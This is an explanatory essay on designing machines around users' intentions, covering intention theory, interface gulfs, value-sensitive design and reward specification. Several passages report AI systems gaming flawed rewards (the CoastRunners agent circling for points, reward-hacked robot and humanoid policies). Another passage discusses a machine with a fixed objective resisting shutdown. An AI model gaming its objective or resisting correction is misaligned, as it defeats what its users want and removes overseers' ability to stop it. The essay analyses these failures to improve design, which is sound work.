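# How machines carry out human intentions, and how to design them around their users' goals

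## What it means for a machine to carry out an intention

A machine that acts for someone, such as a household robot or a program that books travel, has to turn what that person wants into actions it can take. The person usually supplies only part of what it needs. Engineers, psychologists and philosophers have all worked on the missing part. An ordinary request shows what is missing: at six in the evening, someone tells a home robot to "clear the table".

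A woman wants a robot to take the plates, the glasses and the remains of lunch off the table. She also wants it to leave the half-finished drink by her chair, break nothing, and finish before dinner at seven, but she doesn't mention any of this. She would be annoyed if it stacked the plates on the floor, even though that would clear the table. She hasn't thought about the child's drawing under the fruit bowl.

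People leave some expectations out of their requests because other people fill them in. *Tell Me What You Want (What You Really, Really Want)* (Leahy and Siu, 2024) gives the example of fetching something from a room where a baby is asleep, which most people would do quietly even if nobody mentioned the baby. Leahy and Siu argue that designers have to make such expectations explicit for a robot. They thought someone would have to encode the link between milk, refrigerators and kitchens, but current language models already have it. A robot still can't determine from general knowledge alone whether someone has finished a particular drink.

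A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then tune it to follow instructions. An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that plans and acts on someone's behalf using software tools. A robot policy is the rule, now often a neural network, that turns what the robot's cameras and sensors detect at each moment into its next movement.

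Wiener (1960) raised the worry about leaving things out before any of this machinery existed. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* warned that a machine built to win a war game might find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices everything the country cares about, including its survival. Wiener concluded that people had better be sure the purpose they put into the machine is the one they actually have. In the same year, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider was more hopeful in "Man-Computer Symbiosis", which described people setting the goals and judging the results while computers do the routine work in between.

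### Instruction, goal, intention, preference, value

An instruction is the words, gesture or command by which a person conveys part of an intention. A goal is a state she wishes to achieve, in this case a bare table. Norman (1986), in *Cognitive Engineering*, distinguishes the goal from the intention, which he defines as the decision to act to achieve the goal. When someone else does the acting, intention needs a broader definition, as what a person is committed to bringing about, including the purpose and limits she leaves unsaid. Here, she intends the table to be ready for dinner at seven, with the drink and the glassware intact. A robot that swept everything into a bin bag would follow the instruction and achieve the goal but fail to carry out the intention.

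A preference ranks outcomes. She would rather have the dishes in the dishwasher than in the sink, but either will do. A value is a standard she holds to across many tasks, such as not wasting food, which applies to tonight's leftovers even though it isn't specifically about tables.

The difference between a preference and an intention matters most when an obstacle arises. Bratman (1987), whose planning theory underlies much of the later work, treats intention as an attitude distinct from even a strong desire. People weigh a desire against other considerations, but once they form an intention, they treat the matter as settled, tend not to reconsider it, and make further plans around it.

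*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) proposes a design for artificial agents that use their existing plans to limit how much they deliberate. The world changes while an agent deliberates, so it cannot constantly reconsider every option. Existing plans give it a definite problem to solve, such as how to get hold of a book it has decided to read today, and rule out options that conflict with what it has already decided. Because plans rest on incomplete knowledge, the design also includes an override that lets the agent reconsider them when something important happens. If the override is too sensitive, the agent reconsiders constantly, and if it is not sensitive enough, the agent carries on as though nothing had changed.

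The speaker's plan to have dinner at seven works this way. She has bought food and invited people, and she no longer considers spreading her tax papers over the table at half past six. A robot that leaves the job half done upsets all of those plans, while one that ignores her preference for the dishwasher upsets very little. If the guests cancel, she may abandon the plan, but a robot that has only her instruction will keep clearing.

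Bratman and colleagues also hold that plans are, and should be, partial. Someone can decide to buy a book without deciding which route to take to the shop or which credit card to use. This is a problem for designers who want a machine to infer everything a user wants, because the user has not yet decided many of the details.

Some philosophers deny that an intention is a mental state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes their view, inspired by Elizabeth Anscombe, that to intend something is already to be on the way to doing it. Mistakes are a problem for this view, because a person who means to walk home by the shortest route and takes a wrong turn still has the intention, although her steps no longer fit it. But both this view and the view that intentions are mental states treat commitment as part of intention, and commitment is the part that matters for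 delegation.

### Three levels, two parties

Bratman's theory mostly concerns decisions made ahead of time. Pacherie (2008), in *The phenomenology of action*, follows intentions all the way down to the movement and distinguishes three levels:

- A **distal** intention fixes the end and the overall plan, and can do so long before the action: the table will be ready for dinner.
- A **proximal** intention anchors the plan in the situation as the agent now perceives it: this blue plate, from here to the dishwasher, now.
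- A **motor** intention governs the movement itself. Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2019), in *Intentions*, point out that a person grasps the same cup differently depending on whether she means to drink from it or turn it upside down, so even the grip reflects the purpose.

The higher levels stay active once the movement starts. In Pacherie's model, the distal intention still monitors whether each step succeeds and whether the action has side effects that would conflict with the agent's reasons or values. She calls this second check collateral control, and it covers nearly everything the speaker left unsaid about her table. Information also travels from the lower levels to the higher ones. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously*, Bridewell (2022) uses the example of reaching for a pen, where a failed grab can lead to a different movement, a different pen, or a new plan.

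One objection to the model is that motor intentions are not really intentions, since people have only partial conscious access to them and cannot check them directly against their beliefs and other plans. Mylopoulos and Pacherie reply that people check them indirectly, because proximal intentions constrain which motor intentions form and monitoring at all three levels normally catches any drift.

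That reply depends on all three levels belonging to one agent. With the robot they do not. Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026), in *How Systems Treat Intent*, observe that a person who acts on her own intention is both its bearer and its executor, and that an AI system separates the two roles. The owner has the distal intention and the values that go with it. The robot has the gripper. Whichever level a machine ought to serve, somebody has to build the supervision that a human body gets for free. (Writers on human control have borrowed the words "proximal" and "distal" for the reasons a system responds to, which is a related but separate use.)

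### The gulfs between person and machine

Norman begins his account of the separation between a person's goals and a machine with bath taps. The bather cares about temperature and total flow, but the taps control hot water and cold water, so she has to translate one into the other. Norman calls the distance from what a person wants to the controls a machine offers the gulf of execution. The gulf of evaluation is the distance from the machine's state to a judgement of whether it has met the goal. His own refrigerator had both. Its two dials were labelled "freezer" and "fresh food", but they interacted. According to the instructions, the owner had to wait 24 hours for the temperature to settle, long enough to forget what they had changed.

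*Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) judges a language for commanding a machine by whether the user can express what she wants in it, and whether she can do so concisely. A button for clearing tables would be concise, but it could not express "except the drink". Ordinary speech can do both, but it helps much less with evaluation, which is judging whether the machine did what the user wanted. The paper describes an operator who wants to control how fast a tank fills but whose gauge shows only the current level, so she has to watch it and work out the rate in her head. A robot that reports only "done" leaves its owner in a similar position, because she still has to go and find out what happened to the drink.

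Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2024) argue in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* that language models narrow the gulf of execution, since there are no menus or commands to learn, but open a gulf of envisioning, the distance between a person's first intentions and a prompt that anticipates what the model can do with them. They divide this gulf into three gaps: not knowing how to shape the task so that the model can accomplish it (the capability gap), how to put the task into words (the instruction gap), and what to expect of the output (the intentionality gap). Someone who types "Write a toast for Taylor" has skipped the planning she would have done as the writer, so she has no standard of her own for judging the draft.

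Neither a better display nor a better model would close that last gap, because what is missing is in the user's head. Subramonyam and colleagues assemble this theory from cognitive psychology and illustrate it largely with writing tasks. It does not establish how often people encounter each gap, but it fits the table example well. They note that doing a task reminds people of its steps, and that delegating it removes those reminders. Had the speaker cleared the table herself, she would have lifted the fruit bowl, found the drawing and decided what to do with it.

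With both parties in view, the route an intention takes has six steps, and an error can enter at any of them.

| Step | At the table | How an error gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | The owner says "clear the table" | She omits the drink and has no view yet on the drawing |
| Interpreted | A language model works out which objects have to go, and where | It classes the drink as rubbish |
| Planned | Software puts the steps in order | The order leaves the plates until after seven |
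| Acted on | The robot policy moves the arm | The gripper closes too hard on a glass |
| Checked | Robot and owner compare the result with what she wanted | A camera confirms a bare table and nobody looks in the sink |
| Corrected | She objects and the robot changes course | The drink is already gone, or the robot now avoids every glass |

Errors near the top are harder to catch because every step below them can work perfectly. A robot that has wrongly classed the drink as rubbish can plan sensibly how to remove it, pour it away without spilling it, and pass its own check.

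### What designers assume about the user

Designers have handled these problems in very different ways. Ram and colleagues surveyed 198 interactive AI systems from eleven human-computer interaction venues, starting from 1,352 papers published between 2016 and August 2026. They define "intent" as the condition a user's desire or intention places on the outcome, and they describe how each system handles it along six dimensions: how specific it is (using Pacherie's levels as the scale), what kind of detail is missing, how firmly the user holds to it, how directly the user expresses it, who shaped it, and how long the system retains it.

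Their most useful distinction is between three kinds of missing detail. An intent is underconstrained when any reasonable choice will do, as with the shelf the plates end up on. A default is a fair response here. Sonora, a system that builds 3D soundscapes from spoken requests, sets unmentioned details such as volume itself and lets the user change them. An intent is underexpressed when the user has a definite answer that she has not conveyed, as with the drink, so a default may be wrong. Gensors, a system that watches for situations a user describes, accepts example images from a parent who knows what a toddler "getting into mischief" looks like but cannot define it. An intent is indeterminate when the user cares about the answer but doesn't have one until the question comes up, as with the drawing. In these cases designers tend to offer candidates or ask open-ended questions, and the user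 works out an answer by responding to them.

The three cases look identical from the outside, since in each the instruction leaves something out. A system that handles every gap the same way will therefore often be wrong, and Ram and colleagues found that most systems do stick to a single mechanism. They also found that, across all three kinds of gap, systems strongly tend to produce something first and let the user react. That is sensible when a draft takes almost no effort to produce, but a robot can make few drafts of that kind, and the owner's reaction to an empty glass comes too late to help.

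In most of the systems, the machine suggests options and the user selects among them, so both shape the intent, but the software seldom records who contributed what. Ram and colleagues warn that with repeated use, people can mistake a system's suggestions for their own ideas. If that happens, a later check of whether the system did what the user wanted would partly measure the result against the machine's own suggestions.

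The most widespread gap is that almost none of the 198 systems separates a passing wish from a settled intention. They act on whatever the user communicates. The survey covers writing, coding and design tools and excludes systems for operational control, so it is weak evidence about household robots. But the distinction matters more for a robot, because a user can usually undo a mistake in a text editor. If the owner remarks over lunch that she might get rid of that old chair, a robot that treats the remark as an instruction like "clear the table" will throw the chair away before she has decided.

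A system can be highly confident about a wish that a user is only trying out, and guessing her wishes more accurately would not solve this problem. Ram and colleagues suggest that designers model the system's confidence separately from the user's commitment, so that a likely but tentative wish produces a preview or a suggestion and only a firm one leads to action. Bratman and colleagues distinguished desire from intention for artificial agents in 1988, but they applied the distinction to the agent's own plans. Hardly any of the systems in the survey apply it to the user.

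## Why build machines around their users' intentions

The case for designing a machine around what its user intends usually runs like this:

1. A machine pursues whatever objective people give it.
2. People cannot state everything they want.
3. The more capable a machine is, the further it acts from anyone's supervision.
4. So designers should start from the user's aims, stated or not, and keep the machine open to correction.

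None of the three premises holds for every machine, and someone could accept them all and still resist the conclusion.

### Do the premises hold?

For most of the history of AI, engineers gave a machine an objective, such as a score to maximise or a penalty to minimise, and built software that searched for the actions that best achieved it. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes an agent that learned to maximise its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. It circled repeatedly to collect points and never finished the race. The software worked as built, but the score didn't accurately measure how well the agent raced.

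This premise fits language models less well, because developers first train them to imitate what people write. In the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, the AI researcher Stuart Russell (2024) thinks this makes matters worse, because people have goals, and a system that learns to imitate people will probably acquire similar ones. It may then pursue those goals for itself instead of helping anyone else achieve them. His example is chatbots that try to persuade users to marry them. This is an argument from plausibility, and a chatbot could reproduce a marriage proposal from its training text without having any goal. But if Russell is right, the case for starting from the user's aims is stronger, because the machine could have objectives that nobody chose.

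Developers also give language models an objective after the imitation stage. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, software learns to predict their judgements as a score, and further training pushes the model towards answers that score well. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that these people usually judge whether an answer meets a standard such as helpfulness, not whether they would want it as users. The objective therefore already differs somewhat from any particular user's intention before that user starts using the model.

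People probably can't state everything they want from a broad task, even if they try harder, and the difficulty grows with the breadth of the task. Gabriel notes that a designer who can't write down everything people care about will settle for a proxy, a stand-in that roughly tracks the real goal, and that optimizing even a nearly right proxy can be disastrous. For narrower tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people often know how they would trade cost against quality, so a single score can represent what they want reasonably well. A chess program needs only the rules of chess.

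The claim about supervision depends partly on speed. The textbook section *Human-Centred Artificial Intelligence* explains that engineers often build intelligent systems in layers, with fast controllers at the bottom and slower ones above, and that people can usually deal only with the upper layers. A driver can't adjust the anti-lock brakes while they are working, but she can choose the destination. She can also grab the wheel in an emergency if she is paying attention, which becomes less likely as the car does more for her. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) argues that more automation doesn't have to mean less control. If he is right, the loss of supervision is a common result of bad design rather than an unavoidable result of automation.

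If the premises hold for a machine, it follows fairly directly that its design should start from the user's aims. The machine should also be open to correction, because its estimate of those aims may be wrong and because a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to resist being stopped. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) describes a robot that is uncertain about its objective and can treat a person's attempt to switch it off as evidence that it has misunderstood what she wants.

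Another way to respond to the premises is to build narrower machines. Russell himself proposes an AI that only picks the next valid step in a mathematical proof, and it would need to know very little about what anybody wants. So the argument also depends on people building general-purpose assistants and robots anyway, which looks like a safe assumption.

### Safety, usefulness, autonomy and responsibility

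People who agree that machines should be built around their users' intentions want different things from this approach. A hypothetical home robot predicts its owner's wishes perfectly and carries them out before she speaks.

This robot has the right objective and never misreads people, so both the safety and usefulness versions of the argument give little reason to object to it. The safety version is about capable machines that pursue the wrong objective and can't be stopped, and the usefulness version is about tools that waste people's time by misreading them.

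The autonomy version leads to a different conclusion, because the robot's owner makes fewer decisions every week and may lose the practice of choosing even if she gets everything she would have chosen. *Design for Human Autonomy* (Pesch, van de Poel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three things people mean by autonomy: the ability to make intentional decisions, freedom from outside interference, and being able to give reasons for one's choices. *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues, 2025) lists autonomy among the rights that robots should respect, and counts supporting people in acting on their own interests and aspirations as part of respecting it.

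The responsibility version concerns who is accountable when something goes wrong. If the robot serves a guest a dish that makes him ill, the owner can fairly say she never asked for it. Araiza-Illan and colleagues insist that responsible robotics is about the responsibility of people, such as designers, companies and users, and they warn of gaps in which nobody is clearly culpable or has to explain what happened. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) adds that very autonomous systems encourage people to defer to them, which would make the owner less likely to notice the problem.

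A machine that is better at guessing what its user wants would therefore satisfy two of these concerns but could make the other two worse. Addressing all four requires a machine that leaves some decisions to its user even when it could predict them.

### Who makes the argument

Russell makes the safety version, and he builds it on three principles, which *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) restates:

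- The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
- The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are.
- Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Engineers have long built machines that are uncertain about the state of the world, but those machines normally treat the objective as settled. Russell proposes making machines uncertain about the objective too. He models this as an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows at the start. Under certain assumptions, he expects a machine that plays this game well to defer to people, leave alone whatever it isn't sure they want changed, and let them switch it off. In 2024 he reported that such a machine could work out what a player was building in Minecraft and help, but that it was still some distance from replacing a commercial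 chatbot.

Stéphane Doncieux and colleagues, who write about human-centred AI and robotics, point out that an autonomous robot senses, decides and moves with no person in between, whereas a search engine gives its results to a person who decides what to do. Designers therefore have to include people deliberately, by building robots that can interact with them, work out their intentions, learn from them and make themselves understandable. When a robot vacuum cleaner gets stuck, for example, its owner has to find out why and change her home to suit it. Doncieux and colleagues want the robot to adapt instead. They are also more doubtful than Russell about how much a machine can work out for itself. They deny that ethical deliberation reduces to calculating and comparing utilities, so they want designers to settle the ethical questions before the robot enters anyone's home.

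Shneiderman argues that designers should usually aim for both high automation and high human control. He treats the two as separate axes, in place of the ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank devised in 1978 and that engineers still use. At the bottom of that scale the computer offers no help, and at the top it decides everything and ignores the human, so each step towards automation takes control away from the person. A surgical robot is high on both axes because it automates a good deal and lets the surgeon make more precise cuts than she could by hand. A mousetrap is low on both. Low automation with high control suits activities like playing the piano, which people do for the sake of doing it.

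His case rests mostly on examples, which work because the user and the machine handle different decisions. The surgeon keeps the plan while the robot refines the movement. In Pacherie's terms, she holds the distal intention and the robot takes over part of the motor level. AI agents often make the plan as well, so it is harder to see how a user keeps high control unless she can inspect and change the plan before the agent acts.

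Shneiderman also rejects the idea that computers are teammates. He thinks designers who see them as tools will produce better technology and keep human responsibility clear. Doncieux and colleagues, by contrast, call people and robots who build cars together a team. The disagreement is partly about words, but it also affects what designers build, because a teammate needs a model of what its partner is trying to do, while a tool needs good controls.

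Value-sensitive design is a method for designers that combines three kinds of investigation, repeated as the design develops (Friedman, Kahn and Borning, *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*). In conceptual work, designers ask whom the technology affects and which values are at stake. In empirical work, they study how people respond to it, and in technical work, they examine how particular features support or hinder those values. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) lists 14 methods for doing this.

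Pesch and colleagues describe a close relative of the method, Design for Values, which has five phases. Take a robot for an older man who lives alone and sometimes falls:

1. **Find out whom the robot affects and what they value.** He mentions privacy, and his daughter mentions safety.
2. **Turn those values into requirements.** Safety becomes "detect a fall within a minute", and privacy becomes "no cameras".
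3. **Deal with conflicts.** The designers could score the options and pick the best total, or accept any design that meets a minimum on each value. They could also restate a requirement, so that privacy means that no images leave the house, or invent something new, such as a floor sensor that detects falls without a camera.
4. **Build a prototype and test it,** including in ways that nobody intended people to use it.
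5. **Keep monitoring after the sale,** because some effects only show up in use.

The method relies on people to find out what matters, mostly before the machine is running. Russell wants the machine to keep finding out while it runs. Neither replaces the other, because interviews won't reveal whether the man has finished tonight's drink, and once a camera is on the wall, a robot that learns from his behaviour can't learn that he would have refused it.

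### What should the machine follow?

Gabriel distinguishes six things that "what the user wants" can mean. Suppose a man in Paris tells an AI agent on Monday, "Book me the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday, on the work account." His sister is getting married there at noon on Saturday. Whenever he travels, he asks for the cheapest fare but then takes the direct flight. He doesn't know that his brother, whom he hasn't seen for two years, is flying from Paris on Thursday. He has an ear infection and his doctor has advised him not to fly, but he has decided to risk it. The trip has nothing to do with work.

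| What the agent follows | What it books | The problem |
|---|---|---|
| **Instructions:** what he tells it to do | The cheapest ticket, with two stops, landing on Saturday evening | He misses the wedding |
| **Expressed intentions:** what he means it to do | The cheapest flight that lands on Friday | His plan may be a bad one |
| **Revealed preferences:** what his behaviour shows he prefers | The direct flight on Friday, at twice the price | His habits may not fit this trip |
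| **Informed preferences:** what he would want if he were rational and informed | A seat beside his brother on Thursday | The agent has to guess what a better-informed version of him would choose |
| **Interests:** what is objectively best for him | A train that leaves on Wednesday | It overrules a decision he made knowingly |
| **Values:** what it morally ought to do, as he or society defines that | Nothing, until he agrees to pay for the trip himself | Somebody has to choose the moral standard |

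Most researchers agree that a machine shouldn't follow instructions literally. Following intentions takes much more understanding. To help with a wedding, for example, an agent has to know what weddings are and that guests arrive before them. Gabriel thinks researchers are right to work on making machines follow intentions, but he doubts this is enough, because people can intend foolish or harmful things and a fast machine will face choices its user never thought about.

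Behaviour is an ambiguous guide to what people want, even though revealed preferences look more scientific. The man may take direct flights because he hates airports or because his employer normally pays. Both explanations fit his record, but the right ticket now depends on which is true. Gabriel adds that behaviour reveals little about what people want in rare situations, and that people who have had few opportunities may learn to want less than they are entitled to. Correcting for ignorance helps with some of these problems, but a fully informed person can still want to harm himself or somebody else.

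Interests have the advantage that people broadly agree on the basics, such as health, security and relationships, though they agree less about how to weigh them. If the trains were full, his ear would be a reason not to go and his sister a reason to go. Something can also be in a person's interest even though he has no right to it, such as his employer's money.

Gabriel favours principles that combine these elements, so that a person directs the machine within moral limits. John Stuart Mill's harm principle similarly lets people do as they like unless it harms others. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel's definition of values is too vague to put into practice. It proposes treating values as the criteria people use in making choices, excluding those that are merely a means to something else. Designers can at least ask users about these criteria.

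The case also suggests a simpler way to handle much of this. The agent has to understand the man to get from his instruction to his intention. But if it acts on his habits, his health or what he would want if he were better informed, it replaces his decision with something else. It can instead tell him that his brother is flying on Thursday and remind him what the doctor said, then let him decide whether to change his mind. The work account is different, because the money belongs to someone else.

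### Objections

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman questioned whether there is always an intention to serve. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she argued that people use plans as a resource for acting, but that plans don't determine what they do. A canoeist may study the rapids and choose a route, but once in the water she responds to the current. People's aims can also form in response to what happens. The table's owner, for example, has no view on the child's drawing until somebody finds it.

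This is a serious problem for basic assistance games, which assume that the person knows the goal from the start. Researchers have tried models in which people learn their own preferences as they go, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that these still assume the person has a true set of preferences to discover. Suchman's point is a much smaller problem for a machine that works in small steps and accepts correction, because the user can form her aim by reacting to what it does. Her point is therefore a reason to build machines that stay open to correction, rather than ones that infer a goal once and act on it without revising it.

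Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that preferences are the wrong target. People construct preferences from their reasons and values, often on the spot. Some preferences are incomplete. For example, a person may be unable to rank two careers but not be indifferent between them. Preferences also change, sometimes for reasons other than better information, as when a person takes up an art form or adapts to a bad situation. A machine that maximises the satisfaction of its user's current preferences may even shift them in ways she wouldn't endorse.

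They propose that a general-purpose assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't presume to know what the user prefers, doesn't pretend that hard choices have an obvious answer, gives her values priority over a passing request, and respects other people. It still has to learn her preferences to help her, so in everyday use it might behave much like Russell's uncertain machine. The two would differ over a hard choice. A machine that maximises preferences has to rank the two careers somehow, while a good assistant helps her think and leaves the ranking to her, which seems better. The drawback is that somebody has to decide what a good assistant is, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society will have to do this collectively.

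Another objection is that serving people's aims can neglect their welfare. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) observes that developers rely heavily on the preferences that users' choices and clicks suggest, and that a person can click on a link without benefiting from it or acting on her values. This is a good objection to following clicks, but it has less force against following intentions. If a person decides to read the news for ten minutes and then clicks on forty links, her decision already gives the machine a reason not to treat those clicks as what she wants. The objection still has some force, because people also form settled intentions that are bad for them.

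The opposite criticism is that a machine that protects its user's welfare is paternalistic. It has to apply somebody's idea of a good life, and designers can get that badly wrong. Pesch and colleagues cite the criticism that many technologies for disabled people aim to make them live as much like non-disabled people as possible, even though disabled people may have developed their own ways of doing things and want help with those. The disability rights movement's slogan is "Nothing about us without us". When competent adults are risking only their own welfare, the machine should probably inform them and then do as they decide. That rule is much less helpful for addiction, or for a user who can no longer weigh the information.

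Finally, some machines work better when people don't intervene. An airbag, for example, has to deploy before anyone could approve it. Although Shneiderman is interested in human control, he lists airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers among the devices that should act on their own, and he considers too much human control a danger. He approves of ignition locks that stop drunk drivers from starting their cars and of systems that stop train drivers from taking curves too fast. Having a person check a machine doesn't reliably catch its mistakes either. Bansal and colleagues, cited in the textbook section, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

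These examples are evidence against involving users constantly, but the argument doesn't require that. A driver wants the airbag to go off in a crash, and she decided that when she bought the car. A machine can carry out a person's intention without consulting anyone at the time, as long as its designers know what people want from it and have tested it thoroughly. The danger is that designers will believe they have met these conditions before they have. The designers of the Boeing 737 MAX believed that its automatic flight-control system, MCAS, could not fail, so the manual didn't describe it and the pilots weren't trained to override it. Shneiderman would let machines act alone when a task needs a very fast response or when people understand it well and can predict how it will go, but clearing a table in somebody else's home meets neither condition.

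## Writing a goal in a form a machine can optimise

A machine that works without someone approving each step needs the user's goal in a form that software can compute with, which engineers call a specification. They usually write it as a reward function, a set of hard constraints or a formula in temporal logic. Each of these captures some parts of an intention much better than others.

### Rewards, constraints and temporal logic

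A reward function gives a number to each outcome or action, and the machine tries to make the total as large as possible. For the table, a designer might write:

total reward = 10 × (items put away) − 1 × (seconds taken) − 50 × (glasses broken)

The outcomes of the robot's actions are uncertain, so it looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, which is the average across possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In reinforcement learning, it finds that policy by trial and error.

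Reward functions are good for expressing trade-offs. Under this one, a 2% risk of breaking a glass lowers the expected reward as much as one second of delay. The drawback is that a large enough gain can outweigh any penalty, so the robot would break a glass if that saved it a minute. The designer could raise the penalty to 5,000, but then the robot would leave any glass that it had more than a 0.2% chance of breaking.

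A hard constraint rules some plans out whatever they would gain:

maximise 10 × (items put away) − 1 × (seconds taken), subject to P(a glass breaks) ≤ 0.001

Designers can also attach constraints to actions. *Towards a Theory of Intentions for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Gomez, Sridharan and Riley, 2019) uses rules of the form "impossible *action* if *condition*", for example to stop a robot from planning to pick up an object in another room. A rule of the same form, "impossible pickup(drink) if not finished(drink)", could stop a robot from planning to pick up its owner's drink before the owner has finished it.

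Constraints only divide plans into allowed and forbidden. A plan with a 0.11% chance of a breakage is ruled out, while one with a 0.09% chance counts as no worse than a perfectly safe plan. If every plan violates a constraint, the robot has no plan it may follow. Constraints also don't make the robot start the task, since it can avoid breaking glasses by standing still.

Temporal logic adds words about time, such as "eventually" (F), "always" (G) and "until" (U), to ordinary logic:

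F(table clear) ∧ G(no glass dropped)

A formula in temporal logic can specify that the table is eventually clear and that no glass is ever dropped. Software can check a plan against the formula before the robot moves, or check a recording afterwards. Temporal logic handles order and duration well, while both are awkward to express in a reward that scores one step at a time.

Temporal logic is also literal. "Eventually the table is clear" sets no deadline, so a robot that clears the table at midnight satisfies the formula. So does one that clears the table and then puts everything back, because the table only has to be clear for a moment. Requiring the table to stay clear forever would stop anyone from laying it for dinner. A better version is F≤19:00(clear U laid), which means that by 19:00 the table is clear and stays clear until someone lays it.

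A basic formula is either true or false of a plan, so it doesn't favour a quick plan over a slow one. Designers can combine the forms, using logic or constraints to specify what must be true and a reward to choose among the plans that meet those requirements. But in every form, somebody has to connect words such as "clear" and "finished" to things the robot can detect, and designers can't write a term for the drawing under the fruit bowl unless someone has thought of it.

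### What an omitted cost does

Suppose a robot has to carry a jug of water to the kitchen and loses 1 point per second. Route A takes 10 seconds and passes over the owner's laptop, with a 5% chance of a spill that would be as bad for her as losing 200 points. Route B goes around the laptop and takes 14 seconds.

| | Written reward | User's real costs |
|---|---|---|
| **Route A** | −10 | −10 − (0.05 × 200) = −20 |
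| **Route B** | −14 | −14 |

The robot takes route A, although the owner would much rather it took route B. The designer left out spills, which in effect set their penalty to zero. Any penalty above 80 points would have made route B score higher, so he didn't need an accurate figure for the laptop.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) points out that when a language model writes the list of acceptable answers for a training process to reward, more training can't expose or fix mistakes in the list. Good answers missing from the list earn nothing, bad answers on it earn points, and the process has no other definition of a correct answer to check them against.

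A badly trained robot might cross the laptop too, even with a good reward. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching exercise, shows how similar bad training and a bad reward can look. Its software agent moves around a small grid that contains pits. With a reward of +5 for falling into a pit, a poorly trained agent heads for the pit although a better policy is available. With a reward of +20, falling in is the best policy, and the agent learned it in all ten runs. The exercise's creators at first mistook the +5 case for a faulty reward. A designer who sees bad behaviour should therefore work out the best policy under the written reward before changing that reward.

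### How designers get rewards wrong

Such mistakes are well documented in self-driving research. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning to train cars, and studied ten of them in detail. They compared the total reward for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with the total for a car that stays parked. Of the nine reward functions for which they could calculate both totals, seven gave the crashing car the higher one.

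They then calculated how much risk each reward function accepts. If a trip succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends in a crash, driving and staying parked are equally good when

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is the total reward for the trip. Knox and colleagues converted p into kilometres per collision and compared it with accident statistics. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even the strictest favoured driving with a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that teenager. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where this standard is unfair.)

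This is partly because, in at least 13 of the 19 publications, designers rewarded behaviour they thought would lead to good driving. Some rewarded staying in the middle of the lane or penalised changing lanes, which also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Another reason is that all eight teams that described their process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. This catches obvious failures, but the resulting reward may suit only the conditions and learning software that the team tested.

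A designer could defend the low crash penalties because a car that drives badly and is penalised heavily for crashing may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. That seems right, because a crash is equally bad however well the car drives.

These were research prototypes, so the results are weak evidence about the cars now on the road. Three years later, though, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found that researchers in automated driving paid too little attention to designing rewards. The difficulties it listed included conflicts between objectives and differences between regions and weather conditions.

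*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites a classification of reward errors by Pan and colleagues, which also works for the table:

- **Misweighting:** the reward includes the right things at the wrong prices, such as 50 points for an heirloom glass.
- **Ontological error:** the reward measures the wrong thing in place of the right one, such as whether the camera can see any dishes.
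- **Scope error:** the reward covers too small an area or too short a time, so a robot can stack the plates on the floor.

Language models now write many reward functions. Typically, a model drafts the reward as a short program, other software trains a robot with it, and the model revises the program after seeing the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six methods of designing rewards in simulation and found that rewards from language models usually far surpass human-written ones. But high scores didn't guarantee sensible behaviour. A robot trained to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

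In the same work, nine of 67 policies for a simulated humanoid earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling, yet two of the researchers rated all nine as unnatural. This is a small study, but the researchers also wrote simple scripts that made the humanoid hop backwards or rock in place, and these earned about as much reward. The benchmark's reward, which the language models never saw, was therefore faulty as well.

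Describing a goal in more detail does not always lead a language model to write a reward that matches it. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) asked a language model to write rewards for simulated pandemic rules, insulin doses and traffic, where they already had a "true" reward for comparison. They used a measure from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) that compares how two rewards rank the same set of behaviours and gives 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. When the true goal was to maximise average traffic speed, a very detailed description produced a score of 1.00. When the goal was to balance speed against safe distances, an equally detailed description produced a score of only 0.17. For insulin doses that put health risks first, the score was 0.21.

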